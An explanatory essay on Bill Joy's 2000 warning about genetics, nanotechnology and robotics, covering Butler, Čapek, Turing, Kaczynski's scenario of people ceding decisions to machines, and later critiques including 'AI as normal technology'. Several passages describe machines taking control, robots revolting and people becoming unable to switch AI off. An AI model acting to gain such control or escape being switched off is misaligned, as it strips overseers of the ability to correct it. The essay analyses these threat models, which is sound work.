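# Whether the Future Has a Place for Humans: Genetics, Nanotechnology and Robotics

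## The question, the three technologies and the terms

In April 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy argued in an essay in *Wired* magazine that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics threatened to make humans an endangered species. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) asked how people could live alongside such powerful technologies, and whether they should slow down if this could lead to their own extinction. His title raises the wider and much older question of whether the future would still have a place for people if machines came to do everything that people do.

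Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had co-founded. At Berkeley in the 1970s he put together the university's version of the Unix operating system, and he then worked for the US Defense Department's research agency on getting it onto the Internet. He later worked on several microprocessor designs and the programming language Java, so readers could not easily dismiss him as someone who disliked or misunderstood computers. He denied being a Luddite (after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s) and credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life. But in the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar during a conference, he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say that humans were going to become robots or fuse with them, and he began to suspect that his own work was supplying tools for a technology that might replace the species. He had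 spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, and the results still fell well short of what he wanted, so he doubted that a project of that size would go to plan. He had no special authority on biology or nanotechnology, and he said that he came to the subject as a generalist.

### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy abbreviates the three technologies as GNR. Genetics here means genetic engineering, which changes an organism by altering its DNA, often by inserting a gene from another species. It was already in routine commercial use in 2000. Citing the environmental writers Amory and Hunter Lovins, Joy wrote that the US had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release. He thought that some of them, such as rice with added vitamin A, were probably a good thing if developers took proper care. His main fear was that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might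 make a new plague, as a bereaved molecular biologist does in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*.

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre, where the working parts are single molecules or small clusters of atoms. One form is molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements. A physicist friend told Joy in 1999 that it had become practical. Another is the assembler, a proposed machine of molecular size that would build products, possibly including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described how assemblers could provide cheap goods and cures for most diseases. He also described how runaway replicators might consume the living world to copy themselves, a scenario called gray goo. Physicists had once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work, but the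 news about molecular circuits changed his mind, and he now expected the breakthrough to assemblers within about twenty years. The news was weak evidence for that forecast, because a circuit made of molecules is different from a machine that builds with them.

Joy used "robotics" to include artificial intelligence as well as the machines it runs. He based his forecast on Moore's law, the long-standing trend of exponential improvement in computer chips. He expected machines by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which amounts to twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months. He thought this would be enough for human-level intelligence, which is an assumption about software as much as about chips. He had in mind what is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work humans can do, even if it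 costs more than paying people to do it.

Joy was alarmed by a property he found in all three technologies, self-replication, in which an organism, machine or program makes copies of itself. A bomb goes off only once, but if a device and all its copies each make one copy every hour, there are 2ⁿ of them after *n* hours, which is about a million after 20 hours and about a billion after 30. Growth stops when energy, raw material or room runs out, so this arithmetic can't predict how much damage a replicator would do, but a small release could still become a large one. Joy knew the pattern from computer networks, where a program that copies itself can take down machines or a whole network service. He feared the same could happen to physical objects and living bodies.

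But self-replication is much easier for some of these things than for others. A virus already copies itself using the machinery of the cells it infects, so an engineer who alters one doesn't have to add that ability. The designer of an assembler would have to build it in from scratch. A robot that copied itself would need mines, chip factories and power stations, or other robots able to run them. Joy called it only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, which seems to me the kind of optimism about engineering that he distrusted elsewhere.

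Joy also thought that GNR would depend far more on knowledge than on rare materials. To build a nuclear weapon, a state needed, at least at first, uranium or plutonium that almost nobody could get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programs tended to need large facilities. Joy expected individuals and small groups to be able to misuse GNR without rare materials or large facilities, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. Anyone can copy an idea for free, and nobody can take it back once it is out. How much people could do with knowledge alone, without laboratory skill and equipment, is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a virus and a robot.

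### Four senses of having a place

Having a place in the future can mean at least four things. People may be useful, in that others need what they do. They may stay alive. They may stay in control, so that their decisions determine what happens to them. And someone may value them for their own sake, whatever they can do.

In ordinary life, people and animals often have some of these without the others. A pensioner no longer works, but society still provides for her. Farmers stabled and fed draft horses for as long as the horses pulled ploughs, and stopped breeding them for that work when tractors did it more cheaply. An heir who lives on dividends may do nothing useful and still have a vote in the companies he owns. A well-kept dog has food, safety and affection, but no say in anything important.

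Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else and only while it is useful, from final value, which it has for its own sake. The draft horse had instrumental value for the farmer, while an old horse kept in a meadow out of fondness has final value for its owner. The pensioner is harder to classify. Other people may support her because they care about her, but she also votes, has legal claims and paid contributions while she worked. Her security may owe as much to control and past usefulness as to anyone's regard for her. Anyone who cites pensioners as evidence that people without work will be looked after therefore has to say which of these supports would remain if hardly anyone worked.

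People may still be useful after machines surpass them at every task. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the more capable party has other uses for its time.

Joy moved between the four senses without saying so. His title is about being needed, and his opening claim is about survival. The passage that troubled him most is largely about control. Kurzweil had quoted it from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, either people come to rely so heavily on machines' decisions that switching the machines off would be suicide, or a small elite looks after everyone else like domestic animals. People in either future would be alive and perhaps content. Whether they would have a place depends on which sense is meant, and much of the disagreement with Joy comes from people answering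 in different senses.

### Machines as successors before 2000

Almost every part of the worry about robots predates Joy. In June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young Cambridge graduate who was farming sheep in New Zealand and had recently read Darwin. Butler wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them a power of self-regulation that would one day serve them as intellect serves humans. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

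Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. This is an argument from instrumental value, and he saw that it holds only until machines can reproduce without help. He thought that day was remote, but he noticed that machines were already helping to make machines and that people's own interests favored this trend. He concluded that humans should destroy every machine at once, and that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

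It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant his letter. It includes a joke about the courtship of steam engines, and according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, scholars still disagree over whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. His view of machines also changed. In 1865 he described them as additions to the human body, like extra limbs, that had helped to make people what they are. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he returned to his earlier fear and answered the objection that no machine makes a complete copy of itself. He argued that machines of different kinds might reproduce collectively, much as many flowers need bees to reproduce. His argument is still a good reply to anyone who assumes that self-replication means a single robot building a copy of itself.

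In an 1879 chapter that *Babbage Meets Darwin* also discusses, George Eliot's narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the less skilled out of work first and the most intellectual later, until humans die out and leave a planet full of intricate activity but without consciousness. Eliot's version of the idea is bleaker than Butler's because it leaves nobody for whom anything has value, whereas Butler's successors were at least glorious creatures whom people might admire.

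The Czech playwright Karel Čapek dramatized the economics of replacing workers with robots in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 (Čapek, 1923). In the play, a factory makes artificial workers from a synthetic living substance, so they belong as much to Joy's category of genetics as to robotics. Each robot costs 150 dollars, runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour and replaces two and a half workmen. When a colleague boasts of how far prices will fall, the factory's builder, Alquist, says that every worker in the world will be unemployed. The general manager, Domin, agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will be almost free and poverty will end. Alquist replies that this sounds too much like Paradise, and that there was some virtue in toil. Ten years later, no more children are being born. A scientist at the factory says that people are becoming superfluous,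 though he cannot explain how this makes them infertile. Universities petition for limits on production, but shareholders refuse, governments want more robot soldiers, and nobody has the courage to demand a halt.

The robots then revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare as useful because he works with his hands as they do. The robots have plenty of coal, factories and spindles, but they cannot make more of themselves because Domin's wife has burned the manuscript that held the formula. Eight million of them die in a year. Čapek thought critics made too much of the machines. According to an online guide to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he replied in The Saturday Review that he had been much more interested in men than in robots.

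Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, brought the idea into his own field. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. He also expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He discussed control in only a few sentences and did not explain how more intelligent machines would gain power over people who could still switch them off.

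Joy added dates, biology and nanotechnology to this tradition. In Butler's and Čapek's work, a whole civilization makes itself dependent on its machines, step by step and for good commercial reasons. Joy feared that too, but he also feared that a lone individual or a laboratory accident could cause a disaster.

### Four answers

Joy's answer was relinquishment, which means not developing a technology, or not pursuing the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. Others have trusted society to restrain its technologies, as it has restrained earlier ones. Kurzweil wanted humans to keep pace with their machines by merging with them. A fourth answer is to accept machine successors, which the roboticist Hans Moravec already expected when Joy wrote. These camps disagree partly about facts: whether engineered organisms, nanomachines or robots could do what Joy feared, whether human work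 would still earn a living beside AGI, whether those in charge would keep people they did not need, and whether anyone can give up a technology that rivals still pursue. They also disagree about which kind of place matters. Joy would give up some knowledge and wealth to keep people alive and in control. Kurzweil would let people become something else so that they could stay useful. Someone who accepts successors may be content if something worth valuing outlives humans.

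## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

Joy wrote his essay partly as a memoir, and he scattered his reasons among recollections of his grandmother, *Star Trek* and the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Put in order, and in the form that is hardest to answer, they make this argument:

1. Engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots can copy themselves, so the harm from one accident or attack can grow far beyond the act that started it.
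2. People will be able to make them with knowledge alone, so individuals and small groups will gain a destructive power that only states used to have.
3. Companies develop these technologies for profit and in competition with one another, so development will not stop by itself.
4. There is no other way out. A defensive shield would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat, and emigrants from Earth would take the problem with them.
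5. Therefore the only realistic course is relinquishment.

### How well the premises hold

Later in 2000 Joy told Casey Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that a replicator spreads only until it reaches some limit. His argument holds only if that limit lies beyond the damage people could survive, and he offered no calculation to show that it does.

In a talk printed in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *May / June 2000 Bulletin*, Joy added that technologies small and portable enough for a few people to use would be much harder to control. He expected genetics and nanotechnology to become computer work, until the barrier to entry disappeared. But he admitted to Walker that biologists still needed laboratory experiments, so knowledge-enabled mass destruction was still a forecast in 2000.

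The risk of disaster depends heavily on how many people are able to cause one. If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and there are ten groups, roughly the number of nuclear-armed states, the yearly chance is about 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 groups, it is almost 10 percent, and the chance over ten years is about 63 percent. These figures are only an illustration and do not come from Joy, but they show how a world full of careful, well-meaning people could still be very dangerous if enough of them had the means to cause a disaster.

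Joy argued that governments had mostly developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, whereas corporations were developing GNR almost exclusively for the market and could not profit from publicizing its dangers. When Spencer Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, asked him why investors kept funding the fields that worried him, Joy answered that they would not have to pay for the damage if something went wrong. The usual legal remedy is to make developers liable for the harm they cause. But Joy's essay cites David Forrest, a writer on nanotechnology, who argued that no company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so a developer who had to bear that risk would never begin.

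He also thought that projects gain their own momentum. Fear of a German bomb had motivated the physicists at Los Alamos, but they kept working after Germany surrendered. Joy suspected they continued largely because the first test was so near.

Joy's argument against shields starts with Drexler's proposal to build a kind of immune system for the biosphere out of nanotechnology, which would destroy any dangerous replicators that escaped or were released. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He compared it with the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought that local defenses might stop all but a few percent of missiles, but that a national shield was nonsense. Joy told Walker that the general problem with defenses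 is that they have to be perfect. A defense against engineered viruses would have to deal with every threat, including those nobody had yet seen.

This is the weakest of his premises. Autoimmune attack is a danger of shields made of active, powerful machines, and Joy extended the objection to genetics and robotics in only two sentences. A vaccine or a system for spotting outbreaks early has no comparable way of destroying what it protects. Joy also held shields to a standard of perfection that relinquishment could not meet either, though an imperfect defense is still worth having. In the example with 10,000 groups, a defense that stopped nine disasters in ten would cut the yearly risk from almost 10 percent to about 1 percent. Inspectors would achieve about the same reduction by disarming nine groups in ten.

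Joy discussed leaving Earth more briefly. Some people had suggested colonizing the galaxy with self-replicating probes. He asked who would take responsibility for most of humanity, who would be left behind, and thought the emigrants' problems would probably go with them or catch up with them later.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people are able to give up these technologies and that the loss would be smaller than the danger. As evidence that people can give them up, Joy cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and the treaties that followed. To argue that the loss would be acceptable, he appealed to the common-sense view that people's material needs are limited. But his own list of GNR's possible benefits includes treatments for most diseases, so giving it up could lead to deaths as well as the loss of comforts. He mentioned ordinary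 regulation, such as licenses and containment rules, only in a footnote, where he said he was uncomfortable with relying on it, though it is a much milder measure than relinquishment.

Joy proposed that inspectors check compliance as they might for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in computer networks as well as at physical sites. Companies would have to accept inspection in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and The Register (2000), a technology news site, had already expressed doubts about his inspections in March 2000. He never listed the research that should stop, so it is hard to say how much of modern biology or computing would have remained.

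### The passage by Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski's passage, which mentions neither plague nor gray goo, comes from the manifesto that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published jointly in the hope of ending his bombings. His brother read it and recognized him as the author. Over 17 years, Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others. One gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target.

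Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people. Vast organized systems of machines then do all the work, and he sees two possibilities.

In one of Kaczynski's scenarios, people let the machines make their own decisions. People would let them decide more and more because the results were better. Society would meanwhile become too complicated for anyone to make the necessary decisions intelligently, and by then people would depend on the machines too completely to turn them off. Kaczynski does not claim that anyone would deliberately hand over power, or that the machines would seize it. Each step is sensible for the person who takes it, so there is no obvious moment at which anyone would refuse.

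In the other scenario, only a few people keep control. Ordinary people might still control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. The elite would have better techniques for controlling everyone else and would no longer need their labor, so the rest of humanity would be a useless burden. A ruthless elite might kill them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. A kind-hearted one might look after them, providing good physical care, a wholesome hobby for each person and "treatment" for anyone who was dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people need to struggle for goals and reach them by their own efforts, so he expected the elite would have to engineer this need out of them, after which they might be happy but would not be free.

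Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. He also called Kaczynski a Luddite, but said that this did not refute the argument, and he reluctantly saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. Readers of Kurzweil's book learn who wrote the passage only when they turn the page, and Joy handed the book to friends to watch their reactions. This is a fair way to separate an argument from its author, but it also caused confusion. Three years later, Joy complained to Reiss that people who read his essay on the Web could not easily tell his words from the Unabomber's.

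Kaczynski's two possibilities leave out a society in which voters or many owners control the machines. He assumes that human control means control by an elite, remarking that this is how things are already. He also assumes that people whose work nobody needs are a burden on whoever rules. Joy challenged neither assumption. He found support for the passage in Moravec, who thought that robot industries in a free market would bid up the price of necessities until people could not afford to live.

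### Joy's dates and odds

Joy dated several of his technical expectations, though he put no date on a catastrophe.

| What Joy expected | When | His grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics becomes mature and very profitable | Within the decade | Conversations with two researchers in the field |
| The breakthrough to assemblers | Quite likely within 20 years, so by about 2020 | Advances in molecular electronics and the investment they would attract |
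| Machines, in quantity, a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | By 2030 | Thirty more years of progress at the rate of Moore's law or faster |
| An intelligent robot | Possible by 2030 | That amount of computing power |

These forecasts largely depend on one another. Until 1999 Joy had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits in about 2010. The news about molecular circuits persuaded him to extend it to 2030, and he based his date for intelligent robots on that extension. By 2003, when he spoke to Reiss, he was more cautious and thought Moore's law might stop holding in about 2014. He expected at least another decade of progress from conventional silicon, which would bring an improvement by a factor of 100, or perhaps 1,000 with better algorithms.

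Joy cited two estimates of the overall danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", while noting that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy gave no time limit for either figure, and he pointed out that neither included terrible outcomes short of extinction.

Leslie's figure is a judgment he reached by considering various possible dangers. According to Joy's footnote, Leslie thought the risk would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument, which he attributed to Brandon Carter. The argument starts from the idea that people should be reluctant to think they live exceptionally early in human history. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that humanity will end at either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Someone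 picked at random from everyone who ever lives would have a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion in the short history, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance in the long one. Finding oneself among them therefore favors the short history by a factor of 1,000, and a person who had given the short history a 1 percent chance would have to raise that to about 91 percent. This reasoning depends on treating oneself as a random pick from all humans, including those not yet born, which many philosophers reject. Leslie himself said that the argument only revises an estimate someone already has.

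The essay presents Kurzweil's odds as an opinion, without supporting evidence. The two figures therefore show that two informed people were worried, but they don't measure the risk from GNR in particular. Joy's argument did not depend on their accuracy. He recalled that before the first atomic test, the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would destroy the world, and they went ahead. Leslie's figure is 100,000 times as high. Even if it were a thousand times too high, the remaining risk would be a hundred times the one the physicists accepted.

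### Accident, malice and displacement

Joy's argument covers three dangers. The first two are the accidental and the deliberate release of a replicator. The third, described in Kaczynski's passage, is displacement, in which machines take over people's work and decisions without any release. Relinquishment deals with some of these dangers better than others.

Joy's proposal works best against accidents. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture that led to a disaster nobody had foreseen. Such companies have addresses and employees and want to stay within the law, so inspectors could find them and a ban would stop most of them. The ban would not have to be perfect, because fewer laboratories working with replicators would mean fewer accidents.

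Joy's account of the danger undermines his remedy for deliberate misuse. He wrote that verification becomes harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. If a small group needs only knowledge and ordinary equipment, inspectors have almost nothing to look for. Joy's answer was to prevent the knowledge from being created, since nobody can take it back afterwards. This is consistent, but it requires every country to close down lines of basic research before anyone knows where they lead. It could also leave honest scientists without the knowledge to make a vaccine against an attack.

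Machines could displace people even if they could not self-replicate and no small group had dangerous knowledge. Of Joy's premises, only commercial competition bears on this risk, and the machines may work exactly as their makers intended. Biological weapons were a poor precedent here, because states that gave up capable machines would lose the wealth those machines produce, not just a weapon. Verification might be easier, since machines running much of an economy would be hard to hide. But a ban would have to cover nearly all AI that could replace people, however safe each system was. Joy never said whether he wanted a ban that broad. If he did not, relinquishment does not answer the Kaczynski passage, the part of his essay closest to its title.

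### Joy's later views and the nearest views today

Joy told Reiss in 2003 that *Wired* had chosen the essay's title, but that he stood by everything he had written. He no longer wanted governments to do the policing, because he thought centralized schemes such as the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness program did not work. Scientists would have to police themselves, with international organizations promoting ethical conduct, but he doubted they would accept this before a catastrophe. He had written two book manuscripts since the essay. The first was a warning, which he considered unnecessary after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The second offered solutions, but he was holding it back because they did not satisfy him.

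By 2006 Joy's main concern was malicious use. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, summarized Joy's message as a call to limit access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power. Joy's TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (2006), covered technology's promise for health and education as well as its dangers. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower risk* quotes him as saying that more technology could not solve a problem with the management of technology, and that society needed better policy, including the use of markets. Yet a speaker note accompanying a transcript of the talk describes him as reviewing business plans in pandemic defense, among other fields. Working on such defenses is a sensible response to engineered viruses, but it fits badly with his claim in 2000 that they would be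 at least as dangerous as the threat.

Joy seems to have said little in public about the risks of recent AI. The announcement of a talk at Berkeley, CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, described a survey of the field from 1975 to 2025, with some thoughts on managing technology and on the future of AI computing. It also listed him as an investor in an AI company and its unpaid adviser.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has come close to Joy's diagnosis. In August 2026 he told Ina Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that the current course had a very high chance of a net negative outcome. According to NDTV's *Either Greatest Equaliser Or Worst Source Of Injustice*, he named the main risks as permanent job losses, new capabilities for bad actors and harm to children and human relationships, and said that geopolitical and economic incentives were pushing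 too hard toward full speed. He told Karen Weise, in *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates*, that people in the industry admitted their worries in private but kept quiet because so much money was at stake. His account of these incentives matches Joy's point about competition, and like Joy he is a computer entrepreneur with no general dislike of technology. Gates proposes milder remedies, including new taxes, some bans and reserving some jobs for people even where AI could do them better and more cheaply.

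The proposals closest to relinquishment concern superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American writers on AI risk, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should halt its development by international agreement. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, called for prohibiting its development until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Both proposals are narrower than Joy's, since they do not cover biology or nanotechnology and would allow much of today's AI. They also depend less on suppressing knowledge. Developers train the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers that use as much power as a city, and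 inspectors can count chips and find data centers. In that respect, advanced AI is currently more like nuclear weapons, which Joy used as a comparison, than like the technology he feared, which a few people could build with knowledge alone.

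## The case that society keeps technology within limits

Joy complained that people were entering the new century with no plan, no control and no brakes. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid agreed that the dangers were real and that Joy was right to raise them. But they denied that technology alone would settle the outcome, because courts, regulators, markets, professional bodies and protesters also affect what people build and use.

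### Tunnel vision

Brown and Duguid called Joy's mistake tunnel vision. A forecaster extends a technology's recent progress into the future and predicts from it what will happen to society. This assumes technological determinism, the belief that technology determines social outcomes. Brown and Duguid thought that optimists and pessimists shared this belief, which is how *Wired* could swing so quickly from euphoria to dread. They preferred the term co-evolution, meaning that technology and social institutions shape each other, so nobody can forecast one without the other.

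Brown and Duguid's main example is nuclear power. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, predicted that uranium-235 would heat and light people's homes. He expected a reactor the size of a typewriter to drive a car, though families would make most journeys by nuclear rocket. He also expected class, privilege and nations to disappear. He conceded that nobody had worked any of this out yet, but thought only "difficulties of detail" remained. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear plants in the US by the end of the century. When Brown and Duguid wrote, there were about 100. They attributed such failures to unforeseen technical problems, cost, military and diplomatic interests, local protest, rival gas and coal producers, and the regulation that followed.

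Nuclear power stations are a better example of society restraining a technology than nuclear cars are, because the stations worked and the country could have built more of them. Brown and Duguid mention in a footnote that Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to run cars or airplanes. He reached the right conclusion about cars without any theory of society, so Langer may simply have misjudged the engineering.

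Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years, European campaigners put legal and political obstacles in their way, protesters in India attacked seed companies, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up in other crops. American farmers now plant engineered varieties on most of their corn and soybean land, although a supporter of the technology quoted by Brown and Duguid had declared food biotech dead. European farmers grow very little. Public resistance therefore slowed the technology in some places and not in others. Such uneven resistance may be enough to ruin a company's plans, but it would not contain a dangerous replicator if even one country released it.

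### Replicators depend on their surroundings

Brown and Duguid found an early version of Joy's fear in Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically. If population doubles every 25 years while food grows by one unit, then after two centuries population has risen from 1 to 256 and food only from 1 to 9. In fact, world population had grown about sixfold by 2000, and food production had kept up. Farming became far more productive, and people in industrial cities had less need of large families.

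However, Malthus did not expect the population to grow 256-fold. He thought scarcity would hold it down, so he was wrong about how the growth would stop. The growth of Joy's replicators must also stop somewhere, and it matters whether people can choose the limit or will have to suffer it.

Brown and Duguid argued that society can often limit replication, because nothing replicates on its own. An organism or machine needs energy, materials and surroundings it can survive in, so whoever controls these also controls the replicator. Brown and Duguid gave no formula, but a simple one illustrates their argument. Let *R* be the average number of working copies that each replicator leaves before it stops or is destroyed. After *n* generations, one replicator has become *R*ⁿ. If *R* is 2, one replicator becomes 1,024 after ten generations. If harsher surroundings reduce *R* to 0.9, 1,000 replicators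 fall to about 350 after ten generations and eventually die out. Society can therefore stop them without finding every copy, which partly answers Joy's claim that a defense must be perfect.

Brown and Duguid's example from nature is a tropical seaweed that escaped through aquarium outlets and spread over the sea floor off France and California. The habitat was favorable and had no predators, and the seaweeds it displaced, unlike people, could not organize against it. People have limited infections through hand washing, sanitary codes and disease tracking, and they can disconnect a computer from a network to stop a virus. Brown and Duguid also cited Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, who wrote that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled environments. They concluded that the first self-replicating machines would be weak and depend on surroundings that people provided.

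This reasoning is strongest for robots, because people own and can shut down the industries that robots would need. It is weaker for germs. The surroundings of a human virus are human bodies and human contact, so controlling them means keeping people apart, which works but is very disruptive. Brown and Duguid added that a virus which kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, but a virus that an attacker designed to be lethal could still kill a very large number of people before it died out.

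They also trusted laboratories to watch one another, since both rivals and collaborators would notice a leak and know how to respond. This is a good safeguard against accidents in ordinary research, but it offers little protection against a small group working in secret.

### The cost of exaggerated threats

Alarm can also do harm. Malthus wanted to make the lives of the poor so unbearable that they would stop having children, and Brown and Duguid wrote that his extrapolations provided the rationale for the repressive nineteenth-century Poor Laws. Brown and Duguid feared that people who overestimated the new technologies might likewise treat civil liberties as a luxury. Joy's plan for inspections is open to this objection.

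Brown and Duguid wanted people to put as much energy into inventing institutions as into inventing technology, instead of imposing such controls. Americans had done this in the early twentieth century. After decades of rapid industrial growth and migration, they strengthened antitrust law and founded many associations, including the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The nuclear age brought the Atomic Energy Commission and other new bodies. Warnings were part of the process. Oppenheimer's had helped to prevent what he feared, and Brown and Duguid hoped Joy's would do the same.

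If society keeps technology within limits by heeding warnings, failed prophecies of doom are poor evidence that new ones are exaggerated. Some were false alarms, but others may have failed because people acted on them. No one could point to a past technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived it.

### What Brown and Duguid got wrong about machines

On robots, Brown and Duguid relied more on what machines could not do than on institutions. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at Humanoids 2000, a conference at MIT, voted on the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings and collectively rated it zero on a scale from zero to five.

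The claim about language has failed. Large language models can now hold long conversations on almost any subject. The claim about learning is harder to judge, because these systems need far more text than any child hears but can then pick up some new tasks from a few examples. Brown and Duguid also expected software to complement people rather than compete with them, because it was poor at judgment and taste. By 2025 copywriters and translators had suffered substantial job losses.

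No robot has displaced humanity, so the vote at MIT has not proved wrong. But the question had no time limit, and no roboticist could have known that the answer would always be zero. Experts would not agree on that answer now, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI, signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

One of Brown and Duguid's mistaken predictions supports their larger argument that society keeps technology within limits. They doubted that automated decision-makers would soon conflict seriously with people's interests. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new limits of the kind Brown and Duguid had in mind, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

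Brown and Duguid's broader skepticism has held up better. Futurists had announced the end of the city, the book and the nation-state, and all three still exist. No engineered organism or nanomachine has run out of control, although 25 years is a short test. Brown and Duguid had also observed that when explosive growth does occur, as with the World Wide Web, it is rarely predicted. Language models were another case, which Brown and Duguid missed because they assumed that decades of disappointing progress would continue.

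### AI as normal technology

In a newer version of the argument, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They presented it in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the Internet, which changed almost everything but left people in charge.

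"AI as Normal Technology" divides technical change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, sometimes only after firms reorganize or legislators change the law. It depends on what people do with a system, which can differ from what the system is capable of. Most benefits and harms come from use, so people have several chances to intervene between a laboratory result and its effect on society.

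Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized work. Safety requirements slow progress further. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One sign it had learned to use was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

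Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control for similar reasons. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would be switched off long before anyone gave it important decisions. Companies can also audit their systems, monitor them, restrict their access to data and make them fail safely, and more and more human jobs would consist of such work. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise lost its license and was due to close, and Uber sold its unit, while Waymo was cautious and succeeded commercially. But they acknowledge that social media went differently, because harms were hard to trace to the algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators acted slowly. The slow surrender of decisions that Kaczynski described would resemble social media more than a car crash, because no single event would show who was responsible.

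Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Getting people to give money to charity would not be clear evidence on persuasion, they added, since people often do that willingly. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human forecasting to its limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they replied that they were comparing AI with people who use tools, including AI, not with unaided people. By that standard, human ability rises with the technology, but it is unclear how much the person still adds, and in chess, by their own account, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

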